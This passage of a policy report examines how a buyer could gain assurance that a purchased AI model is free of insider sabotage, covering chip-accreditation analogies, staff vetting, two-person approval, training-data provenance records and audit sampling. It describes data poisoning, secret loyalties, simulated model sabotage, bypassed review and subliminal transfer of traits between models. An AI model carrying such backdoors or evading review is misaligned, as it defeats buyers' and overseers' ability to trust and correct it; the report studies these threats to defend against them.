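Accreditation is unlikely to disappear. DMEA was still running the scheme in 2026, and the Department of War (the administration's current name for the Defense Department) lists a $3.13 billion contract that lets the government place orders with GlobalFoundries for ten years.

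### Looking for changes in the chip itself

Both approaches examine how a chip was made. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues, a German and Belgian team, examined the chips themselves. They compared four real chips from successive generations with their design files, looking for standard cells that somebody had added or replaced. Standard cells are the small ready-made blocks that make up a chip of this kind, and each does one logical operation.

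Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not alter finished chips, so one team member secretly changed the design files in ten places per chip so that they no longer matched the hardware. The others ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the altered files, cell by cell.

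| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

The team found an impressive 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, and the 360 false alarms were few enough for a person to check by eye. The three misses were all replaced cells on the newest chip tested, and even that chip used technology from the early 2010s. The team hoped that sharper images and better software would catch such changes.

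Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, tested that hope on the same images. Their improved software caught all 40 changes. But the catalogue used for each of the four chips included cells that do different jobs and look nearly or exactly alike from the back. The problem was worst in the newest generation, and they expect it to grow as chips shrink. The changes in the original test were random, but an attacker who deliberately swapped one of these cells for its lookalike would probably escape this kind of inspection however good the microscope.

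Coleman's panel thought it extremely difficult to alter a chip unnoticed at the factory. Dorschel and colleagues argue that an employee with access to the design files could swap a cell alone, which makes the panel's confidence look a little high. They did not check whether electrical tests would catch the swap, so the disagreement remains open.

The remedy adds little overhead if the designer applies it early enough. Leaving the indistinguishable cells out of a 28-nanometre design increased its area, delay and power use by less than 0.05% each. Any look-alike an attacker inserted would then stand out, because the design would contain nothing it resembled. Inspection still destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample and has to assume that the rest are the same.

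### How far the comparison with a model holds

Puschner's team could compare every cell with the chip's design, but nobody can check a model's weights this way. A developer specifies the data, code and settings, and training produces the weights, so no document gives the correct value of any weight. A buyer also cannot count on having a clean version of the model for comparison, because if an insider poisoned the data before training began, the company never had one.

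Copies of a model are easier to check than copies of a chip. A chip factory has to turn a design into a physical object, and something can go wrong with any copy. The equivalent step for a model is copying a file, and a hash shows whether the copy is exact. Unlike inspection with an electron microscope, a hash check leaves the product intact, so the ministry can check every copy it installs.

Everything before that, from collecting the data to picking the final checkpoint, is more like chip design. Coleman's panel rated design as high-risk, and both image-comparison studies assumed the design was honest. The good detection rates therefore apply to a part of the problem that hashes have largely solved for models, and provide very little evidence about the 75 people who can change a model during its development.

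Quantifiable assurance applies better to AI training. Training systems log a great deal automatically, and a reviewer could ask much the same questions as in a chip factory, such as why the run stopped for nine hours, why a dataset's hash changed halfway through, and whether anybody holds a copy of the weights that is missing from the records. The panel thought data-based checks suited highly automated factories best, and a large training run is also highly automated.

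However, engineers at a chip factory know what a normal batch looks like because the factory has made thousands. An AI company trains only a few frontier models and changes its methods each time, so its reviewers have far fewer runs to compare with one that looks odd. Some attacks would not look odd, such as 250 poisoned documents among billions, or the simulated sabotage by Gemini 3.1 Pro that left a normal log. Records would help most against people who restart runs, swap files or copy weights, if those people cannot edit the records.

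Accreditation has a different weakness. Coleman's panel said it was reasonable to assume that cleared staff have not subverted a chip, but impossible to prove it. The same would be true of cleared AI engineers and of the executives who can order them to bypass a control. AI agents add to the problem, because background checks on staff can't show whether an agent that edits the training code is trustworthy.

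The chip programme gives some support to the claim that a closed workforce cannot build the best product, but does not prove it. The panel found that the older controls on people were incompatible with the most advanced factories. However, GAO attributed the loss of leading-edge supply to the cost of factories, industry consolidation and the Pentagon's small orders, and did not blame security clearances.

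Restrictions on staff could well do more damage to AI companies, because these companies compete for a small number of researchers from many countries. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people in the invented case could not get clearance. The company would have to train a separate model for the ministry with the other 600, or keep the 400 away from the model it sells to everyone, and few companies would do either for one customer.

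### An accredited foundry for models

A government could still accredit an AI developer in much the same way, by clearing its staff, inspecting its premises, approving its procedures and requiring sensitive agencies to buy from it.

The best reason to accredit makers is that testing the finished model works poorly. Lamerton and Roger's audits missed even a fairly crude secret loyalty. If a buyer cannot detect disloyalty in the model, it makes sense to look harder at the people who could put it there. A government can do this more thoroughly than a customer. It can investigate employees' foreign ties and return every year. It can also place its own assessors inside the company, as the chip programme does with its suppliers.

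Accreditation would also help with secrecy. If the ministry wanted to train a model further on classified reports, somebody at the company might see them, and the chip programme is best at deciding who may see classified material. A long-term contract could also guarantee supply, which matters to a customer whose provider can withdraw a model at short notice.

The first argument against accrediting AI developers concerns their training data. An accredited chip factory receives a finished design from a customer it knows, but an accredited AI developer would still take in trillions of tokens from the open web, contractors' work and text from other companies' models. Giving every employee a security clearance would not keep out poisoned documents that a stranger had put online.

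Accreditation could also leave a government dependent on one developer, as the Pentagon was on IBM, because very few companies can train a frontier model. If the government paid for a separate model instead, it would bear the whole cost of a training run for a product with few users, and the model might soon fall behind commercial ones. A slightly older model may be adequate for summarising reports, but much less so for defending networks against attackers who use the newest one.

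Accreditation also requires trust in the accreditor. A state that decides who may work on the only approved model is well placed to plant a secret loyalty to itself. That state's defence ministry may find this risk acceptable, but a ministry, bank or hospital in another country has much less reason to accept it and would need evidence it could check itself.

On balance, the case for a closed, fully accredited developer looks weak, and the panel's layered approach is more promising. The company would train its model with its usual methods and staff, and keep detailed records for independent reviewers. Cleared staff on accredited premises would handle the stages where one person can do the most damage or that involve secrets, such as the last rounds of post-training, the storage of checkpoints and the signing of the release. In the invented case, that would mean clearing about 75 people instead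 of 1,000.

That arrangement would not remove a backdoor already in the model when the cleared staff received it. Hu and colleagues found that poison from pre-training can survive later training on clean data. The ministry would therefore also need evidence about the 15 billion documents, and a cleared team at the end of the process could not supply it.

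## Vetting the people and limiting what each can change

Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic in 2026 made the nationality of AI staff a matter of national security. The dispute with the Pentagon began over what the military could do with Anthropic's Claude models, and foreign staff were a side issue.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to an appeal brief by Anthropic (2026), the Pentagon worked under those terms until September 2025, when it began to insist on "all lawful uses". The company refused, and in early March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

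In a court declaration the same month, the Pentagon also argued that Anthropic's foreign staff, many of them Chinese, raised the risk. Anthropic answered that many leading AI companies employ foreign nationals, and that any danger from them would be the same whatever its contracts allowed. It also quoted the government's statement that it would not have acted if the company had accepted the disputed term. This is good evidence that the designation arose from the terms of use, but it does not show that foreign staff are harmless, because a risk shared by all the leading companies still affects the buyer.

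Anthropic also pointed to the Top Secret clearances that a Pentagon agency had granted its premises and personnel after 18 months of vetting. AIChief, a technology news site, reports that an Anthropic executive cited this vetting in response to the complaint about foreign nationals. But the US government ordinarily gives clearances only to its own citizens, so a buyer can learn very little from them about how Anthropic checked its foreign employees.

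Hegseth had used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. The judge's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record "slim", and *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports a finding of "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) explains that both rulings can stand because they concern different laws.

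The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) opens by summarizing its grounds. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. The summary does not mention foreign staff, but the law could apply to them. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which would cover a single employee who inserted a backdoor.

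Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The designation that the appeals court had upheld therefore remained in force.

### The Commerce Department's letter

The second dispute was directly about foreign persons. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic it needed a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. Commerce lifted the controls on 30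 June after two weeks of negotiation.

The settlement covered only those two models, and the government could send a similar letter about the next one. Officials had already floated a general ban on foreign employees' access to frontier models, according to reporting that Just Security cites, and dropped it from a June executive order after companies objected. If the invented ministry depends on a model it has bought and a government suddenly locks out a large share of the people who maintain it, repairs will be slower and the remaining staff will have fewer colleagues to check their work.

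### Deemed exports and technology control plans

The letter relied on an old idea in US export law called a deemed export. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country of nationality. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under the rule, so an engineer's obligations can change when they get a green card.

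Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have for decades used technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under which conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan lets most foreign employees work normally and isolates the few tasks that need a licence.

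AI companies would have to adapt the information-security element. An aircraft maker can tell who saw a controlled drawing by logging who opened each file. But an unreleased model can produce controlled information that no file contains, for instance when an employee tests whether it can help design a weapon. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees type into internal models and what the models produce.

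Some tasks will still need a licence. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. There are exceptions for nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception for nationals of China, the largest source of foreign-trained elite AI researchers. Under the separate rules for military technology, US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. A company might have to exclude these employees from certain weapons-related evaluations, but not from its models in general.

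Technology control plans are meant to stop information from getting out, so they only partly address sabotage. A foreign researcher who can only read results may leak them but cannot plant a backdoor, while an American engineer, who needs no deemed-export licence, may be able to overwrite a checkpoint unsupervised. The ministry should ask whether the company has a technology control plan, but even a good one could leave the access of all 75 people who worry the ministry most unchanged.

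### Screening by contacts and by access

The US rules on military technology contain a more useful idea about whom to screen. One provision says that nationality alone does not disqualify an employee of an approved foreign recipient. If the employee has no clearance from the host government, the employer has to look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries:

- regular travel there
- continuing contact with their agents or nationals
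- business or financial ties
- other conduct that suggests the person might divert technology

For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security suggests borrowing from Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which sets out the 13 guidelines US agencies use to decide who may hold a clearance. Some cover foreign influence and foreign preference, but most apply equally to someone who has never left the United States, including those on debts, criminal conduct, drug use and past handling of protected information. A relative abroad does not automatically count against an applicant. The adjudicator considers how close the relationship is, which country is involved and whether someone could use the relative to pressure the applicant.

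Governments already vet people more deeply when they could do more damage, and Just Security proposes the same for AI companies. The SL5 Standard for AI Security, from the SL5 Task Force, has a similar scheme with five levels of sensitivity. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a grade of protection meant to withstand the most capable states. The table applies Just Security's simpler version to the invented company.

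| Access | People (invented) | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work on the training systems | 700 | Immigration status, and government lists of restricted persons |
| Unreleased models, or evaluations involving weapons and cyberattacks | 225 | Review of contacts, travel and foreign business |
| Raw weights, safeguards, post-training data or saved checkpoints | 75 | Detailed questionnaire, SEAD-4 factors, continuous vetting |

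The bottom row goes further than the proposal, which reserves its strictest checks for people who could move raw weights or disable safeguards. A buyer worried about sabotage would also apply them to everyone who can alter what the model learns. Continuous vetting means the checks continue after hiring, so new debts or a new business partner abroad can prompt another review.

Vetting is more complicated because the company operates in four countries. SEAD-4's criteria include loyalty to the United States, which is ill-suited to a British engineer in London and worrying if the buyer is another country's defence ministry. Investigators also find it much easier to check someone who has lived under their own jurisdiction for ten years than someone who has moved between three. The same grade of vetting may therefore rest on quite different amounts of evidence in different offices.

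### Who does the checking

A private company cannot search intelligence files when it vets staff. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum doesn't require it and gives companies no right they could enforce in court. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to go further and treat the labs' security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision.

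Government help would also ease a problem with employment law in California, where most frontier companies are based. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires employers that hire an outside firm to investigate someone's background to disclose the scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because nobody would give a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

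Just Security describes two ways around this. The government could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state's procedures for a short list of sensitive AI jobs. Both would work, but both would make it harder for people to correct mistakes, as the California law allows, and the article discusses this problem only briefly. An engineer who loses access because of a secret recommendation may never find out that the file confused her with somebody else, and the company could not check the reasoning either. If Congress does override the state law, it should probably give employees another way to appeal, perhaps to a cleared reviewer who can see the file.

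### How much nationality should count

The argument for treating some nationalities as riskier is that states can pressure their citizens. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An employee who was honest when hired could later be pressured through threats to a parent's pension or a brother's job. There are also real cases, such as that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

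But the United States could hardly build frontier models without foreign researchers. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Among researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other top AI conferences, 38% had earned their first degree in China. The Chinese government runs its own recruitment programmes, and a researcher turned away by an American company may well go to work for a Chinese one.

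Screening by nationality also misses some people who might act for a foreign government. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who worked at Twitter, was found guilty in 2022 of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which wanted information about its critics. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai can face the same pressure as a colleague with a Chinese passport, but would pass any test based on citizenship.

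The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 illustrates the difficulty, though the accusation is so far unproven. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with hiding a recorder in a conference room, and that officials believe he wanted to capture conversations about the company's technology. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026) reports that he is a Saudi national, and Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026) reports that he joined the company in 2025. These reports describe an allegation of spying, not of tampering with a model.

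If the allegation is true, a screen aimed at Chinese nationals would not have stopped the accused employee. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device around 30 September, and the FBI has released a picture that it says shows him checking the device. The public evidence therefore came from monitoring the premises rather than from a background check.

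Screening by nationality can also break the law. In 2023 General Motors paid a $365,000 penalty to settle a Justice Department complaint that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens. In 2022 the department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, after several prosecutions of academics had collapsed and critics had said that it treated people of Chinese descent as suspects.

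Screening by contacts is better, but it can turn into screening by nationality. Nearly every immigrant has "continuing contact" with nationals of the country they left, if only with family. A reviewer has to ask whether anyone could use a contact as leverage, and whether the person has been open about the contact. The country still matters, because only some governments coerce relatives. It should affect how carefully the company looks and what access it grants, but should not by itself decide whether the company hires someone.

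### What a good screen would catch

Suppose, in the invented case, that 2 of the 1,000 people secretly work for a foreign intelligence service. The company has a screen that catches 80% of such people and wrongly flags 5% of everybody else. On average, the results would look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Not compromised | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
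| Total | 51.5 | 948.5 | 1,000 |

The screen flags about 52 people, and only about 3% of them (1.6 out of 51.5) are compromised. It has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of catching both spies and a 36% chance of missing at least one. The company would have to investigate about 50 innocent employees and might still employ a spy afterward.

If 400 of the 1,000 employees are foreign nationals and the screen is based mostly on foreign ties, nearly all the false alarms could involve them. About one foreign employee in eight would then face unfounded suspicion.

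The 80% figure is invented, and it may be too high because a competent intelligence service would choose recruits with clean records. Nobody can measure the true rate, since a spy who passes the screen and is never caught is counted as an honest employee.

Screening works better on a smaller group. Suppose that both spies are among the 75 people who can alter post-training data or checkpoints, which is where an intelligence service would want them. Screening those 75 would flag about five people, and on average 1.6 of them would be spies, or around 30% of those flagged. The company could investigate five people properly. But the chance of missing at least one spy is still 36%, and one spy acting alone may be able to compromise the model.

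### Taking away the power to act alone

Under two-person approval, no change takes effect until a second authorised person agrees to it. In the example, a spy who gets through the screen would need the other spy as an accomplice. If the two pass or fail independently, the chance that the screen misses both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the same service prepared them in the same way, they might pass or fail together, and the chance could be as high as 20%. Both figures are well below 36%, and the rule protects equally against Americans, foreigners and people whose grievances began after they were hired.

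Here is how it might work when an engineer wants to add 2,000 conversations to the post-training data:

1. The engineer submits the file with a reason, and the system records its hash and her name.
2. Software compares the file with the existing data and shows what is new. A colleague from another team reads a sample that the engineer did not choose.
3. The colleague approves that exact hash. If the engineer alters the file afterwards, the approval lapses.
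4. The system writes both names to a log that neither of them can edit.
5. The training program refuses to load any file without a matching approval.

The last step is easy to neglect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated sabotage worked because that check was missing, and whoever changed Grok's system prompt in May 2025 bypassed xAI's review. If staff can put a change into effect without review, a rule requiring review will mostly restrain people who meant no harm.

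Approval has limits even when software enforces it. A reviewer cannot read 60,000 conversations, the number in the training file Lamerton and Roger used to give a model a secret loyalty, and a sample of 200 could easily miss a few hundred poisoned ones. Reviewers also get tired and start approving whatever a trusted colleague sends. Requiring a second person's approval makes an attack riskier for the attacker and creates a witness, but that person may not notice the poisoned data.

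Separating duties reduces the damage from one bad decision. The people who prepare data should not run the training, those who run it should not control its logs, and whoever signs the finished model should belong to neither group. An insider would then need help from people with different managers and skills. Small teams find this hard, and researchers dislike it because it slows experiments. A company could reasonably exempt early experiments and apply the rules only to runs that might become a released model, as long as nothing moves between the two without review.

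The ministry should also ask who controls the approval system. If four administrators can switch off the two-person rule, the number of people who can change the model alone falls from 75 to four, not to zero, and those four need the deepest vetting in the company. Turning off the rule should also take two people. The count leaves out the cloud company's administrators, whom the developer does not employ and some of whom may work abroad.

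Executives are the hardest case, because they can order both people to approve. The rules should not exempt them or give them standing access to weights or training data that their work does not require. An emergency override is necessary, but it could require approval from someone outside the executive's chain of command and automatically notify the board. Staff also need a protected way to refuse and report an order. These measures would not stop a chief executive whose whole senior team was willing to help, but they would force the scheme to involve more people and leave more records.

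When a change needs a second person's approval, an AI agent should not count as that person. If an engineer's own agent approves her change, she has in effect approved it herself. Two copies of one model are not independent either, because they would share any backdoor or objection to a training run. An agent can usefully check a file that no human has time to read, but the approval should come from a human who did not launch the agent.

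### What a developer can attest about its staff

The ministry does not need the names of the 1,000 people, and a list would be a gift to any intelligence service that stole it. It needs to know how many people could do what, and how the company checked them. In the invented case, a signed statement might read:

- On 1 December 2026, 1,000 people in four countries could log in to the training systems. This includes contractors with accounts.
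- Seventy-five could propose changes to post-training data or saved checkpoints, and none could put one into effect alone.
- All 75 had passed the company's strictest vetting within the previous 12 months. An outside auditor read 20 of their files, chosen at random.
- Four administrators could alter the approval system, and any alteration took two of them.
- Staff used the emergency override three times during the training run, and the auditor examined each use.
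- No executive was exempt from these rules.

Such a statement can still expose people if it is too detailed. A breakdown of nationalities by team would identify the only Iranian in a group of six, so the company should merge small groups or leave nationality out. It should also not publish how many employees in a particular office failed vetting, because colleagues would soon link the number to whoever had left.

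The company could also sign a hash of the full access list, with a long random number added so that outsiders cannot confirm guesses about who is on it. If a dispute arises two years later, an auditor who receives the list and the number can check that nobody has changed the list since. The hash cannot show that the list was complete. To check that, the auditor would have to compare the list with the accounts that exist on the machines.

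The developer can attest to much less about contractors like Katya, whom a data company hired and checked. The developer can repeat what the data company says about its workers, but it has better evidence about the examples they wrote, because it has those examples and can examine them.

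## Accounting for the training data

In the hypothetical case, nobody can read all 15 billion documents, so the ministry depends on what the company recorded as it collected them.

### What a usable record contains

Nobody could keep notes on every document by hand, so a company would keep one record for each portion of the data, such as a week's crawl of a group of websites or one delivery from a supplier. An invented record might look like this:

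| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | 212,000 pages from 40 engineering forums, with the address of each page |
| Date | Collected 3–9 February 2026 |
| Licence | Public pages; the crawler skipped sites that had opted out |
| Collector | Company crawler, version 8.1, run by the web data team |
| Filters | Spam filter 5.2 removed 31,000 pages; duplicate filter 2.0 removed 12,000 |
| Hashes | One for the portion as collected, one for the 169,000 pages left after filtering |
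| Write access | Six named staff; any change takes two of them |

The two hashes are the main protection against tampering by an insider. An auditor can run the same filters on the original portion and should get 169,000 pages with the second hash. If somebody added 250 documents during filtering, the auditor's hash won't match the second one. This works only if the company kept the original copy and the filters give the same result every time.

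Banerjee and Aarne describe how an insider could also attack the filters, by replacing a good filter with a worse one or corrupting it during development. They suggest planting known malicious samples to see whether the filter catches them. They also suggest splitting the filtering work between teams so that few people understand the whole system, although they concede that this slows the work and gives those few people more power.

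For a web page, the company needs a hash of the text as well as the address, because the page may change. Even a perfect record of a forum page doesn't establish who wrote it. The supplier of a licensed collection can sign a hash of each delivery, but may have bought the material from somebody else. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to treat outside data with extra suspicion, and think suppliers still lack good ways to prove its integrity.

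The contractors who write and grade examples often work in many countries, and the data company knows their names but the developer usually doesn't. The developer can ask the company to label each example with a permanent code number for the worker, along with the worker's country, the instructions, the date and the reviewer. If a worker later comes under suspicion, the developer can find everything that person contributed. The developer can also cap how many examples each worker supplies. If an attack required 250 examples and the cap was 100, the attacker would need at least three accounts. An attacker could get around the cap by using accounts that other people share or rent out, and the records would be wrong if a contractor pasted in a chatbot's answer, because they would list it as human work.

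### Committing to the data without publishing it

Few developers would hand their training data to a customer, because it is a trade secret and some of it is private. A developer can instead commit to the data before training starts. With four documents, A, B, C and D, it would work like this:

1. The company hashes each document.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D.
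3. It joins those two new hashes and hashes the result. It gives this final hash, called the root, to the ministry.

Changing one letter of any document would change the root. To prove later that document C was in the set, the company shows the ministry document C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The ministry recomputes the root without seeing the other documents. For 15 billion documents, the proof would need about 34 hashes instead of two.

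Proving that a document was absent requires a more elaborate commitment. Meiklejohn and colleagues use a secret key to calculate a position for each document from its contents, so the company can prove a document is absent by showing that its position is empty. They also add a random number to each document before hashing it, so that no one can work out its contents by hashing guesses. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took a tiny fraction of a second. They expect the method to reach billions of entries with disk storage. At the same speed, the ministry's 15 billion entries would take four hours.

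A proof of absence covers only the exact text, so a company could truthfully prove that it left out a known poisoned file and still have trained on a copy with one extra space. The root also does not show that the company trained on these documents and nothing else. Proving that requires separate evidence from the training run.

A common format would help buyers follow such records from one model to the next. C2PA, an industry coalition, is best known for signed labels that show where a photo or video came from. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends these labels, called content credentials, to datasets. A signed file lists the training, test and evaluation portions with a hash for each, and can list every file inside them. The model's credential lists the dataset as an ingredient. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the new data, and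 each checkpoint's credential can list the previous checkpoint and the data used since.

C2PA also warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order in which it sees the data, so a list of documents should also record their order. The credentials suit open datasets better than secret ones, because a list of addresses and hashes reveals a lot about the data. A developer could put the Merkle root in the credential instead of the list.

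### Where an audit should look

Suppose that 250 of the ministry's 15 billion documents are poisoned, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The ministry's auditors pick 1 million documents at random. The chance that they pick at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − 250/15,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1.7%

At a minute per document, the audit would take one person more than eight years. A 95% chance of reading at least one poisoned document would require about 180 million documents and 1,500 years of work, and the reader would still have to recognise the poison.

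Software can check every document, but it has to be extremely accurate. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to supply 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne make this calculation for a larger model and conclude that the attacker's share of the data would still be tiny. In the ministry's case it would be one document in 60,000. Filters also discard clean documents, and one that wrongly rejected 1% of them would remove about 150 million.

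The odds change completely if the auditors know where to look. Suppose that all 250 poisoned documents arrived in one delivery of 50,000. A random sample of 1,000 from that delivery has a better than 99% chance of including at least one, and a person could read it in 17 hours. Auditors can narrow the search in several ways:

- Sample most heavily from portions that one person could have changed alone.
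- Compare the hash lists of successive versions of the dataset, and demand a reason and two approvals for every document that appeared or vanished.
- Rerun the filters on the original portions and read whatever should have been removed.
- Compare web pages with an independent archive from the same date, and read any that the archive lacks or has in a different form.
- Search for rare strings that recur across documents from one contributor, since a backdoor usually takes many examples to teach.

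These checks are aimed at insiders who tamper with the data after collection. They would do little against a stranger who posts poisoned data on a public website, because the company would correctly record the page's address, date and hash. The search for rare strings might find the poisoned data, but it would miss an ordinary-looking trigger such as the file path Hu and colleagues used.

### When another model wrote the data

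An auditor who finds the right document may still see nothing wrong with it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they called "subliminal learning", in a study that *Nature* published in April 2026. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls, then had this "teacher" generate sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to owls, they trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on the sequences. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, against 12% for students of a neutral teacher. Worse traits also passed on, and one student proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

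Cloud's team found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the models had independent starting weights. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to move its weights in the direction the other's had moved.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) replicated subliminal learning, but its strength varied between models. Each student model was trained on 10,000 filtered number sequences. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of a neutral teacher. Gemma showed a smaller effect and Ministral hardly any. Chess moves also carried preferences, though more weakly than numbers.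 The most worrying result for an auditor is that a simple classifier could barely tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.50.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% without it, close to the 9% before training.

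In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues traced the trait to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce. When they removed that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait. They argue that traits don't transfer between different models because each model represents concepts differently.

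In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not strictly require the teacher and student to share a base model. They ran thousands of trials on small open models and counted the students that named the teacher's favourite animal more readily than any student in the control group.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
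|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia models, and the last is for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. Transfer between different models was usually slight, but the largest rise in the third row's group was 61 points. An attacker could look for pairs of models with transfer this strong. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, which contradicts the claim that the effect comes only from LoRA. They cite two other studies in which preferences transferred between model families through filtered prose.

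None of these experiments transmitted a trait as complex as a secret loyalty, and most used models far smaller than the ministry's. Still, they give good reason to record where generated text came from, since reading the text may not reveal a problem. Banerjee and Aarne recommend noting which model generated each sample and taking the most care with text from the same family as the model being trained. That remains sensible, but text from other families isn't safe by default.

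The record should include the generating model's prompt as well as its name. The teacher model that preferred owls was ordinary GPT-4.1 with a different prompt, so a hash of its weights would have matched the clean version. The record should also cover models that shaped the training without writing any of the text, since a list of documents would omit them. In one of Tang and colleagues' set-ups, the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for the next token, yet the student still acquired the teacher's preference.

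Each model that generated training data needs its own record, and so do the models that helped train it. The company may be unable to trace this chain to the end, especially where it bought text from another developer. But if somebody later finds a backdoor in one of the generating models, even a partial chain would show which newer models learned from it.

### What developers disclose now

The main public source on a model's training data is a summary that the EU's AI Act requires. The European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* explains this duty, which has applied to all providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.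 Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty began.

Developers were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January. AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Ireland, counted 39 in August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It graded most of them C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers named Common Crawl without giving the version, and none named the websites it had crawled. AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

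It also found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later named GPT-5.6 as a source of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, so unless Luna's summary covers both models, outsiders can't trace that data any further. The AI Office has begun to press for more information, sending its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

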